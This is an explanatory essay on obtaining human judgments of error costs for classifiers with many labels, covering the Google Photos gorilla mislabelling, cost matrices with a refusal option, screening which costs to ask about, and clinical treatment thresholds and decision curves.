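# Eliciting the costs of different errors from people for AI systems with many output categories

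## Why some labelling errors cost more than others

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "dog", "bridge" or "person". Similar programs identify bacteria and recognise faces. All of them make mistakes, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. To make a program avoid the worst ones, its designer has to give it numbers for how bad each mistake is. Those numbers have to come from people, because no collection of photographs contains them. Cost elicitation means getting these numbers, for instance by asking people which of two mistakes is worse, or how large a risk of one they would accept to avoid the other.

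The best-known example comes from Google Photos, an app released in May 2015 that labels the people, places and objects in users' pictures. On 28 June 2015, web developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had correctly recognised his brother's graduation but had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both of them Black, as "gorillas", according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). The New York Times wrote in *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) that this use of the word "echoes centuries of racist tropes". Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), and it stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

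### Russell's diagnosis and proposal

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) uses the case to distinguish two jobs that a classifier can do. The first is perception. The network outputs, say, a 70 percent probability that a dog is a Norfolk terrier and a 30 percent probability that it is a Norwich terrier, and another part of the system decides what to do with that information. This job requires only accurate probabilities. The second job is deciding. Posting a label on someone's photograph is an action with consequences, so unless the system is never wrong, its designer must specify the cost of mistaking a thing of type A for a thing of type B.

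Russell says it is unclear exactly how the error came about, but thinks Google's algorithm almost certainly minimised a fixed measure of loss in which every error cost the same. Mistaking a person for a gorilla would then have counted as much as mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier. Russell infers this from common practice and offers no inside account of the system. Two former Google employees gave The New York Times a different explanation, that the company had put too few photographs of Black people into the training collection and had asked too few of its staff to try the feature before release. Both explanations can be true. Poor data would have made the system's probabilities less accurate, and with equal costs it would have required no more certainty for the label "gorilla" than for any other.

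Russell adds that thousands of labels give rise to millions of potentially different costs, which Google could hardly have written down in advance even if it had tried. Russell proposes a system that stays uncertain about the costs. It would occasionally ask its designer a question, such as whether it is worse to mistake a dog for a cat or a person for an animal, and it might decline to label a picture when it is very uncertain about the costs. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the general reason for keeping this uncertainty: a designer can replace unknown costs with their average only when no further evidence about them is available.

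The book covers this proposal in a single paragraph and leaves most of the work to the builder, from wording the questions to reconciling conflicting answers.

### The cost matrix and the decision rule

Suppose a system has K output categories, or labels, and assigns exactly one to each photograph. An error type is an ordered pair of labels, the true one followed by the one the system assigned. The order matters because calling a person a gorilla is a different mistake from calling a gorilla a person. The cost matrix is a K-by-K table whose entry c(i,j) is the cost of assigning label j when the true label is i.

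Chung, Lin and Yang (2015), in *Cost-aware Pre-training for Multiclass Cost-sensitive Deep Learning*, set the problem up in this form, with no negative entries and zeros for correct answers. Their examples show how ordinary unequal costs are. Many bacteria are either Gram-positive or Gram-negative, and mistaking a species of one group for a species of the other should cost more than a mix-up within the group, because it can lead to ineffective treatment. A face-recognition system that mistakes a government employee for an impostor causes a little inconvenience, but mistaking an impostor for an employee can do serious damage. Costs like these, where c(i,j) differs from c(j,i), are asymmetric.

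When the system meets a new photograph it does not know the true label i. It has only a probability P(i) for each possibility. The expected cost of an output is its cost averaged over what the photograph might truly show, weighted by those probabilities, and the decision rule is to pick the cheapest output on that measure:

choose the output j that minimises Σᵢ P(i) × c(i,j)

Refusal, the option of giving no label, is compared with the labels in the same way. It has its own column in the table because it also has a downside, which is that the owner will not find an unlabelled photograph in a search.

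If every error costs 1, the expected cost of output j is 1 − P(j), and the rule picks the most probable label. A designer who never thinks about costs has therefore still chosen a cost matrix, in which all errors cost the same. Any other choice requires filling in the matrix, and Chung and colleagues point out that the rule needs every entry.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Confusing the two terrier breeds, in either direction, costs 1. Calling a gorilla a person costs 5, since the picture turns up in the wrong search and nobody is insulted. Calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000. Refusal costs 2, whatever the photograph shows. The part of the table that concerns people and gorillas looks like this:

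| True label | Output "person" | Output "gorilla" | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0 | 1,000 | 2 |
| gorilla | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Now suppose a photograph for which P(gorilla) = 0.99 and P(person) = 0.01. The expected costs are:

- "gorilla": 0.01 × 1,000 = 10
- "person": 0.99 × 5 = 4.95
- refusal: 2

So the system refuses to label the picture, even though it is 99 percent likely to show a gorilla. Without the option to refuse, the rule would select "person", a label that is almost certainly wrong but would do little harm if wrong. That label would seem odd to a user, which is a good practical reason to include refusal as an option.

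The system gives a label only when the label's expected cost is lower than the cost of refusing. For "gorilla", 1,000 × P(person) must be less than 2, so P(person) must be below 0.002. For "person", 5 × P(gorilla) must be less than 2, so P(gorilla) must be below 0.4. The system therefore needs a probability above 99.8 percent to answer "gorilla" but only above 60 percent to answer "person", and it refuses in between.

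With the terriers, by contrast, the system picks the likelier breed. At Russell's 70/30 split, "Norfolk" has an expected cost of 0.3, "Norwich" 0.7 and refusal 2. Even at 50/50, a guess has an expected cost of only 0.5. A system with equal error costs and the same refusal option would make the same choices about the terriers, which suggests that many entries in a large cost table may never need careful thought.

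The same figures show why counting errors is a poor way to judge a whole system. Anyone with correctly labelled test photographs can count how often a system makes each type of error and record the counts in a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose that over a million photographs, one classifier swaps the two terriers 1,000 times and makes no other mistakes, while another makes only ten mistakes, each time labelling a person as a gorilla. Multiplying each count by its cost gives 1,000 for the first classifier and 10,000 for the second, even though the second makes a hundredth as many errors.

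### How far good costs would have helped

The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, and Chung and colleagues name inaccurate probability estimates as the main drawback of applying costs at the moment of decision. The gorilla example requires precise estimates, because a threshold of 0.002 is useful only if the system can distinguish a 0.1 percent chance from a 1 percent chance.

Suppose the former employees are right, and the network had seen so few Black people in training that it assigned P(person) = 0.001 to Alciné's picture. Labelling the picture "gorilla" would then have an expected cost of 1, while refusing to label it would cost 2, so a system with a sensible cost matrix would still have published the label. Raising the cost of labelling a person "gorilla" from 1,000 to 10,000 would have prevented this, but the system would also have refused to label more pictures of real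 gorillas. So even if Russell is right about Google's loss function, a better one might not have prevented the incident. We cannot tell without knowing what probabilities the system assigned to those pictures.

A plain cost matrix also has only one entry for calling any person a gorilla, though the insult is much graver when the person is Black. Chung and colleagues also consider a more general setting in which each example has its own list of costs, which would capture this difference. In a plain cost matrix, the entry has to stand for either an average case or the worst one, and respondents (the people whose judgments of cost the designer seeks) have to know which of the two they are being asked about.

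### Whether Google Photos still refuses

Google's fix was a blunter refusal than the one Russell has in mind, since it applied to the whole label however clear the picture was. Russell notes that by early 2018 the app's response to a very clear image of a gorilla with two babies was "Hmm . . . not seeing this clearly yet." According to the copy of a *Wired* article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had removed "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the 2015 incident and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

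In the most recent proper test, in May 2023, New York Times reporters collected 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects and searched them by keyword. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, though the collection included all of them. Apple's photo app did much the same; its only hits for "gorilla" were pictures containing the word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Both apps could find lemurs, which are primates that few people would mistake for humans.

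The block on gorillas was in force in 2023 and may well still be, but later evidence is thin. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated page, says the block was still in place "nearly a decade later", but it reports no test of its own. ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (2026) relays complaints that the app's new AI search has trouble finding a monkey at the zoo, which could be due to the old block or just a weak search tool. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" return nothing while "hemp" works, so Google does still seem to suppress some search words, though this doesn't show whether the gorilla block remains.

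Google's stated reason is in effect a comparison of expected costs. A spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell joined Google as a researcher after the incident and worked with the Photos team. Mitchell supported removing the label "at least for a while", weighing how often anybody needs to label a gorilla against the harm of spreading a racist stereotype. Mitchell also said that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will come to light.

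In the terms of the worked example, that is a very high cost. For a clear picture with P(person) = 0.0001, the label "gorilla" has an expected cost of 0.1, so the system should use it. A designer who still refuses to allow the label is either acting as if the error cost more than 20,000 or doesn't believe the probability of 0.0001. Such doubt would be reasonable at Google, whose software had already made this kind of error. A person familiar with a later episode told the newspaper that a Google home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal tests. The implied cost may also include damage to Google's reputation, as the computer-vision researcher Vicente Ordóñez suspected, which is different from harm to the person in the photograph.

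### What nobody has to ask

Some features of the cost matrix, such as its unit, don't affect any labelling decision, so there is no point in asking people about them. Multiplying every cost, including the cost of refusal, by the same positive number multiplies every expected cost by that number, so the same output still has the lowest expected cost. If all the example's figures are multiplied by seven, the expected costs for the doubtful gorilla photograph become 70, 34.65 and 14, and the system still refuses. Respondents can therefore set the cost of one error at 1 and judge how many times worse the others are, without having to price an insult in dollars. A unit is needed only when someone has to weigh labelling errors against something outside the matrix, such as the hours that respondents spend answering.

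Adding the same amount to every cost in a row, including the cost of refusal, does not change the decision either. If the row is for true label i and the amount is a, the expected cost of every output rises by P(i) × a, so their order stays the same. For example, adding 3 to the whole "person" row turns the three expected costs from 10, 4.95 and 2 into 10.03, 4.98 and 2.03. A designer can therefore set the cost of each correct answer to 0 by subtracting it from its whole row. People then need to say only how much worse than the correct label each wrong label would be, and how much worse no label would be, without rating how good a correct label is.

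Leaving refusal out of the adjustment changes decisions. If the 3 were added only to the costs of the two labels, a photograph certain to show a person would cost 3 to label correctly and 2 to refuse, so the system would stop labelling portraits. For the same reason, a flat refusal cost of 2 assumes that people mind a refusal equally on every picture. If a correct label is worth more on a wedding picture than on a picture of a car park, refusing the wedding picture also costs more, and a respondent would have to supply both figures.

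The rule also shows when a question like Russell's, which compares mix-ups between dogs and cats with mix-ups between people and animals, is useful. Each decision depends on the cost of the possible error relative to the cost of refusing. The terrier cost and the gorilla cost affect the same decision only if one photograph might show either a terrier or a person. Comparing two unrelated errors still helps when refusal costs the same in both cases. Suppose a terrier mix-up is half as bad as a refusal, and calling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times as bad as a terrier mix-up. Calling a person a gorilla is then 500 times as bad as a refusal, which gives the threshold of 0.002.

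## How many costs have to be known

Setting the cost of every correct answer to 0 fills in only K entries of the cost matrix, one for each label. That leaves K(K − 1) entries, the count that *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019) gives for a general cost matrix. A system with 1,000 labels has 999,000 of them, and one with 20,000 labels has about 400 million. Refusal adds at most K more, one for each true label, which hardly changes the total.

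### The work of filling in the whole table

Suppose a respondent needs 10 seconds for each answer and works 2,000 hours a year. Rating every error type once then takes about 2,800 hours for 1,000 labels, or nearly a year and a half of work. For 20,000 labels, it takes about 555 person-years.

Yes/no questions need more answers. Suppose a respondent places each cost in one of 20 bands, each twice as high as the one below, so that together they run from 1 to about a million. Each answer can at best halve the number of bands still possible, so finding the right one takes an average of at least log₂ 20, or about 4.3, answers if all bands are equally likely. Ranking all the errors from least to most costly takes even more answers. There are 999,000 factorial possible orders, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 18.5 million, so no scheme of pairwise comparisons can guarantee the right order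 with fewer than about 18.5 million questions.

| Method | Answers, 1,000 labels | Hours, 1,000 labels | Answers, 20,000 labels | Person-years, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating per entry | 999,000 | 2,800 | 400 million | 555 |
| Placing each cost in one of 20 bands | 4.3 million | 12,000 | 1.7 billion | 2,400 |
| Full ranking | 18.5 million | 51,000 | 10.9 billion | 15,000 |

The full ranking takes the most work and gives too little information. It yields only an order, but the decision rule depends on whether an error is 5 or 500 times as bad as a refusal.

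All the figures assume that one person answers each question once and makes no mistakes. Asking three people triples the hours. Ten seconds per question is also a guess, and probably too short for a question about two beetles that the respondent has never heard of.

AI laboratories already collect human judgments in these quantities. To train chatbots, they ask people which of two answers is better. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model, lists 1,418,091 such comparisons that the company collected, more than enough for one rating per entry at 1,000 labels. Those comparisons were also harder work than rating a labelling error, because the annotators wrote the prompts themselves and a conversation with one of its answers averaged about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words). *PosterReward* (2026) describes HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million annotated comparisons of pictures.

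Collecting a million ratings need not be slow either. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024), which promotes the crowdsourcing company Rapidata, reports more than 2 million responses in a few days. At that pace, 400 million ratings would take about 200 times as long as Rapidata's project.

The largest count comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one. Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports more than 82 million votes, but Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports only "more than 10 million". The higher figure would be enough to rank all the errors for 1,000 labels four times, while the lower one would be enough to sort them into the 20 bands but not to rank them. However, these people came to the site to use AI models, and a page of questions about mislabelled beetles would attract far fewer volunteers.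 *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of 40 million preference pairs, but language models did part of the judging.

So the number of costs is not a barrier at 1,000 labels, at least for a large company. With 20,000 labels there are too many, since even one rating per cost would take nearly five times as many answers as the higher count for Arena.

### Most error types hardly ever occur

Few of these entries affect the system's decisions. The cost of calling a teapot a rattlesnake matters only if "rattlesnake" is a candidate label for a picture that might show a teapot, which almost never happens with a decent classifier.

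Researchers have long tested image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its usual test set has 50,000 images, so a classifier with a 10 percent error rate makes 5,000 errors. Even if every error were of a different type, they would cover only about 0.5 percent of the 999,000 possible error types.

Current results are close to this. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole test set and scored ten models on the 48,114 images that show at least one of the 1,000 categories. The best model got 91.4 percent right, which leaves about 4,150 errors. The weakest, a general-purpose model that also handles text, got 74.9 percent right and made about 12,100 errors, which could cover at most 1.2 percent of the entries. (This counts one true label per photograph. A third of the images have several valid labels, so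 one wrong answer can stand for more than one error type.)

### Why frequency alone cannot pick the questions

Very rare errors can be very costly, and a test of 50,000 images gives little information about them. Asking only about the errors that turn up in testing would be convenient, but it could miss some of the costly ones.

If an error type occurs in a fraction p of all photographs, the chance of not seeing it in n photographs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This chance is 5 percent when pn is about 3. If an error type never occurred in 50,000 photographs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its frequency is therefore about 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000.

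If such an error has a cost of 1,000, the figure used earlier for calling a person a gorilla, it could add 0.00006 × 1,000 = 0.06 to the average cost per image. All the ordinary errors together add 0.1, at a 10 percent error rate and a cost of 1 each. A single error type that nobody has seen could therefore do more than half as much damage as all the errors people have seen. Ruling this out by testing alone is slow, because a designer would need about 3 million correctly labelled images without a single instance of the error to show that it adds less than 0.001 per image.

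The bound applies to one error type chosen in advance. The unseen types cannot all be as frequent as the bound allows, because their frequencies would then add up to far more than 100 percent.

It also assumes that users' photographs resemble the test set, which can be badly wrong for pictures of people. Suppose the test set has 50 images for each of 1,000 labels, one of which is "person". If the system never called any of those 50 people a gorilla, the 95 percent upper bound on how often it does so is still 5.8 percent of pictures of people. Such pictures are one in a thousand of the test set, so the bound across all test images is again 6 in 100,000. But if 30 percent of users' photographs show people, the bound becomes 1.7 percent of all photographs, nearly 300 times as high. A designer should therefore work out the bound for each true label and weight it by how common that label is in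 actual use.

### A screening rule

A better rule for choosing questions combines the highest frequency that the evidence allows with the highest cost that anyone might reasonably assign:

ask about error type (i,j) if f(i,j) × m(i,j) > t

Here f(i,j) is the upper bound on how often the error occurs per photograph, m(i,j) is a generous ceiling on its cost, and t is the largest contribution that the designer is willing to ignore. If t is 0.001, which is 1 percent of the total from ordinary errors, and users' photographs do resemble the test set, the rule works out like this:

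| Sightings in 50,000 images | Upper bound on frequency (95%) | Ask if the cost might exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 in 100,000 | 17 |
| 1 | 9.5 in 100,000 | 11 |
| 5 | 21 in 100,000 | 4.8 |

A designer can set the ceilings without making a million separate judgments, by sorting the labels into a few groups and choosing one ceiling for each kind of mix-up. Grouping labels this way is much more powerful when it is used to set the costs themselves. For example, Hartnett and colleagues divided the ImageNet labels into 100 "sensitive" and 900 "insensitive" ones. They set the cost of calling a sensitive thing insensitive at 200, the reverse at 5, confusing two sensitive labels at 2 and confusing two insensitive ones at 1.

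Those four numbers can also be treated as ceilings on the costs. An error type that never appeared in testing is then worth rating only if its ceiling is above 17, which is true only of the 100 × 900 = 90,000 errors with a ceiling of 200. Errors with a ceiling of 5 are worth rating only if they appeared at least five times, and the rest only if they appeared many more times than that. Rating the 90,000 takes 250 hours, compared with 2,800 for all error types, and adding every error type that appeared in testing would take at most another 14 hours.

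Hartnett and colleagues chose their costs mostly arbitrarily and assigned labels to the two groups at random, so the example shows only how the arithmetic works. Even so, their experiment suggests that a rough cost table changes a system's behaviour a good deal. When one of their classifiers chose the label with the lowest expected cost instead of the most likely one, its average cost on unaltered images fell from 6.47 to 2.38 and its accuracy fell from 68.3 to 61.2 percent.

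The ceilings are the weak point of the rule. If nobody at the company realizes that an error could be insulting, its ceiling will be 1 and respondents will never be asked about it. It is safer to give a high ceiling to every error that involves a person, a weapon, a medicine or something people might eat, and let respondents lower it. An unnecessary question takes somebody 10 seconds to answer, but if the ceiling is too low, the error may go unnoticed until a user finds it.

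The entries that fail the screen each add little, but there are hundreds of thousands of them, so a designer should give each one a default cost for its group instead of zero.

The frequencies can also be estimated from the system's own probabilities. Adding up P(i) over all the photographs that the system labelled j gives the expected number of times it mistook i for j. This works on photographs that no person has labelled, and it gives a figure above zero even for errors that never appeared in a test. But if the probabilities are wrong, the result will be too, so a designer would do well to take the higher of the two estimates.

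### People grading ImageNet errors

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of five researchers reviewed by hand 676 apparent mistakes that a strong model had made on 20,000 ImageNet test images. The panel decided that in 298 of these cases the model was right, the case was unclear or the reference label was at fault. It rated 40.7 percent of the other 378 as major mistakes and the rest as minor.

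Major mistakes were those that a person who understood the categories would find obviously wrong, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle. Calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog, was minor. These grades measure how silly a mistake looks, not how much harm it does. A photo app that calls dough a jigsaw puzzle harms no one. Calling a death cap by the name of a similar edible mushroom would probably count as minor, yet it could kill someone. The grades therefore can't serve as costs, but the study shows that a small panel can grade several hundred errors.

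Some of those cases took much longer than 10 seconds. To decide whether a yellow car was a taxi, the reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and then looked up what taxis there look like. They were checking whether an error had occurred, which a respondent who only rates costs does not have to do.

The 378 mistakes gave 481 confusions between categories because some images had several valid labels. Most of the confused pairs occurred only once or twice and none more than five times, so new images would probably produce many new pairs. The list of confused pairs also changes with the model. A second, slightly better model corrected 209 of the first one's mistakes but made 170 apparent mistakes on images the first had got right. Costs attached to pairs of labels remain usable for as long as the labels do, but a designer who asks only about the current model's errors will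 have to start again with the next model.

Later work has tended to replace the reviewers with rules. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) argues that manual review is slow, needs trained experts and gives inconsistent results. Their program sorted the errors of 962 models, using 161 hand-made groups of similar categories. It gave each error the mildest explanation that fitted, and counted the error as severe only if none fitted. The share of severe errors fell as accuracy rose. Vasudevan and colleagues had found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix the major errors first, but they had compared far fewer models and defined severity differently. If Peychev and colleagues are right, then as classifiers improve, a growing share of their remaining errors are confusions between things that look alike. This is only partly reassuring,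 because mistaking a deadly death cap for an edible mushroom is one of these confusions.

*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) uses an even simpler rule with two levels of severity. For 37 breeds of cats and dogs, an error is severe if it mistakes a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat. The classifier made 4,280 errors, of which 1,843 were severe. For skin lesions, an error is severe if it confuses a malignant growth with a benign one. Such a rule could supply ceilings for the screen, but it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally severe, when missing a cancer is surely worse. The skin-lesion system has only seven labels and hence 42 error types. A doctor could rate them all in seven minutes, so there is little reason to replace the doctor's judgment with a rule.

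Human review is still done, but often last. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) describes a plan for two people to each assess 200 of 27,537 persistent errors, but none of the 400 ratings had been collected.

Faulty reference labels complicate any count of errors. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12 percent of the original labels in the ImageNet test set are wrong. The problem is worse in collections of difficult images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined the images in the ImageNet-Hard test that came from ImageNet, and found that 32 percent of those reviewers could settle have no correct label. For the screening rule, a false sighting matters little because it leads at worst to an unnecessary question. A missed sighting is more serious. If a photograph of a person has the reference label "gorilla", a system that gives the same answer is marked correct.

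### Systems that write text

No table could list every pair of true and false outputs for a system that writes free text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different answers of 20 tokens, and most questions have many acceptable answers.

Laboratories get around this by having people judge whole answers. Meta's annotators, for example, picked the better of two answers and said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or hardly better. A program trained on these choices can score answers that no person has seen. But the scores do not show what was wrong with an answer or how the system's designer should weigh an insult against a false statement. To find that out, the designer has to replace the list of labels with a taxonomy of errors or harms.

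People can grade errors in text when there are few categories of error. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) recounts an experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues, who showed people pictures with written descriptions that each contained one kind of error, such as a wrong colour, age, gender or type of clothing. Participants rated the quality of the descriptions, with lower ratings meaning more severe errors. The ratings differed significantly between colour and age, between colour and clothing type, and between gender and age.

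Microsoft's filter Azure AI Content Safety grades the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in a text, each from 0 to 7. With seven levels above zero for each of the four harms, there are 28 costs, which a respondent could rate in about five minutes. People would still have to supply these costs because the levels only rank severity, so a text at level 6 need not be three times as bad as one at level 2.

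Such a small set of costs leaves out some kinds of error. A polite answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, so it would presumably score 0 on all four scales. To cover wrong doses, a designer has to think of them and add a category before any respondent can say how bad they are.

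## Asking for a threshold, as in clinical medicine

Few people could say offhand that one error is 500 times as bad as another. They may find it easier to say how large a risk of the worse error they would accept, and their answer implies how many times as bad they consider it. Doctors make this kind of judgment whenever they treat someone without being sure of the diagnosis. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the arithmetic in 1975 and extended it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

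### The treatment threshold

Suppose a doctor has no more tests to run and must either treat a patient or not. Treating a healthy patient costs C_FP (for "false positive") and failing to treat a sick one costs C_FN (for "false negative"). Correct decisions cost 0, as in the cost matrix. If the probability of disease is p, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and not treating has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Treating is therefore the cheaper choice when

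p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, p_t, at which the doctor is indifferent between the two actions. We can calculate the ratio of the costs from a doctor's threshold, because C_FN/C_FP = (1 − p_t)/p_t. A doctor who treats at 10 percent and above considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

Thresholds differ greatly between diseases. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat for malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

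A threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally bad side effect in 1 percent of patients. The threshold is then a 10 percent risk of heart attack, since a tenth of that is 1 percent. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5 percent, even though people still considered the two harms equally bad.

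The 1980 paper added the option of a further test, which gives two thresholds. Suppose a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, and a free and harmless test detects 80 percent of sick patients and clears 90 percent of healthy ones. The doctor should send the patient home if the probability of disease is below 1.4 percent, treat at once if it is above 33 percent, and test in between. In the earlier photo example, refusal is likewise the best choice at intermediate probabilities.

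### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin found a way to compare diagnostic tests without settling on one threshold, which they published in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They give each test a score called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP is the number of sick patients the test picks out, and FP is the number of healthy patients it picks out. The last factor, C_FP/C_FN, is the cost of a needless treatment as a fraction of the cost of a missed case. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20 percent risk of prostate cancer considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For him, the formula subtracts a quarter of a found cancer for each unnecessary biopsy.

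Vickers and colleagues illustrate the method with men whose routine blood test suggests prostate cancer. One in ten of them has the dangerous, high-grade kind. A second test detects 40 percent of these cancers and clears 90 percent of the other men. Among 1,000 men, it therefore picks out 40 of the 100 with high-grade cancer and 90 of the 900 without. At a threshold of 10 percent, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09 × 1/9 = 0.03, which is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The same calculation at other thresholds gives:

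| Threshold | Missed cancer, in unnecessary biopsies | Use the second test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these scores over the whole range of thresholds. Here the second test is the best of the three options at any threshold from 6.9 to 30.8 percent. Two doctors with thresholds of 8 and 25 percent disagree about the costs by a factor of nearly four, but both should use the second test. If nobody would set a threshold as high as 31 percent, someone choosing between the options only needs to ask whether the threshold is above or below 7 percent.

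Someone still has to decide which thresholds are plausible, and researchers usually do this themselves. Vickers and colleagues stop their curve at 20 percent because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk of high-grade cancer before a biopsy. For prostate cancer in general, *A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer* uses a range of 10 to 40 percent, because hardly any man would choose a biopsy at a risk below 10 percent. The method is still used for machine learning. In September 2026, *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applied it to screening for opioid misuse, with thresholds from 5 to 50 percent. A missed case costs 19 times as much as a false alarm at the 5 percent threshold, and the same as a false alarm at 50 percent.

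### Doctors' stated and actual thresholds

Researchers have three main ways of finding a doctor's threshold. They can ask for it directly, present written cases (vignettes) and see which ones the doctor would treat, or infer it from decisions about real patients. *Decision threshold models in medical decision making* (Scarffe, Coates and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 95 articles on thresholds and found 18 that used regression to estimate the probability of disease at which doctors switch from one action to the other. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) inferred thresholds from doctors' recommendations because doctors had proved poor at estimating the probabilities that direct questions require.

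Asking for a threshold and inferring one from practice can give very different results. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, studied the drugs that hospitals give to prevent blood clots. They surveyed 214 physicians and examined the records of 47,889 patients at the same group of hospitals. To infer a threshold from practice, they estimated the clot risk at which a patient had an even chance of getting the drug. They also took two thresholds from a published model of the drug's benefits, harms and price. The last column below converts these thresholds into error costs.

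| Source of the threshold | Threshold | Failing to protect a patient who will get a clot, in needless treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' median answer | 5% | 19 |
| Physicians' practice | 1.25% | 79 |
| Model, including the price | 1.0% | 99 |
| Model, ignoring the price | 0.3% | 332 |

The gap between the first two rows may be partly due to the wording. The survey asked what probability of a clot the physicians would "consider high risk", which is not quite the same as when they would treat. The median answer was also the exact midpoint of the scale, which ran from 0 to 10 percent. But a differently worded question gave a similar result. The physicians were asked how many patients they would treat to prevent one clot, and their median answer was 50. Since the drug prevents 46 percent of clots, this implies a threshold of about 4.3 percent (Mittman and colleagues print 5.4 percent,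 which does not follow from their formula).

Practice is also an imperfect measure of values. Only 26 percent of the patients had a risk above 1.25 percent, but 61 percent got the drug. Hospitals have encouraged its use for decades and have quality measures that reward it, so some physicians may have prescribed it out of habit or to comply with policy.

The gap is even larger for tuberculosis, this time between stated thresholds and calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) found only five studies that estimated a threshold for the disease. In one, 28 health professionals in Rwanda put the threshold at 52.5 percent, which implies that a needless treatment is slightly worse than a missed case. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8 percent, which implies that a missed case is 35 times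 as bad as a needless treatment. In another study, 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh gave a median threshold of 25 percent, while the calculated threshold was 2.9 percent.

In Rwanda, the threshold calculated from respondents' estimates of the individual harms was close to the one calculated from published figures. In South Asia, the two were within a factor of about two. So the disagreement arises mostly when people combine the harms into a single threshold. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians count a death caused by an unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. When the Rwandan calculation included regret and the cost of treatment, the threshold rose to 11.9 percent, still far below the one respondents stated. A designer should respect the stated threshold if this aversion to causing harm is a considered value and correct it if the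 aversion is a mistake, but cannot tell which it is from the threshold alone.

Vignettes show how much a threshold can depend on the patient. In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, doctors considered hypothetical patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. Their treatment threshold was 79.6 percent for a stable hospital patient and 3.4 percent for an unstable one. These thresholds imply that missing a case was about 0.26 times as costly as a needless treatment for the stable patient, and 28 times as costly for the unstable one. The two ratios differ more than a hundredfold, but a plain cost matrix would treat both misses as the same type of error.

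Doctors also disagree about the same patient. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of a patient with a 50 percent chance of a blood clot in the lung. Forty would have treated the patient in the standard version, but only 16 would have when the treatment offered less benefit relative to its harm. So the doctors responded to costs as the threshold formula requires. The participants also used two sliders to rate how much they would regret failing to treat a patient who needed it and treating a patient who didn't need it. The ratio of the two ratings for the standard patient ranged from 0.75 to 49.5, which corresponds to thresholds from 57 percent down to 2 percent.

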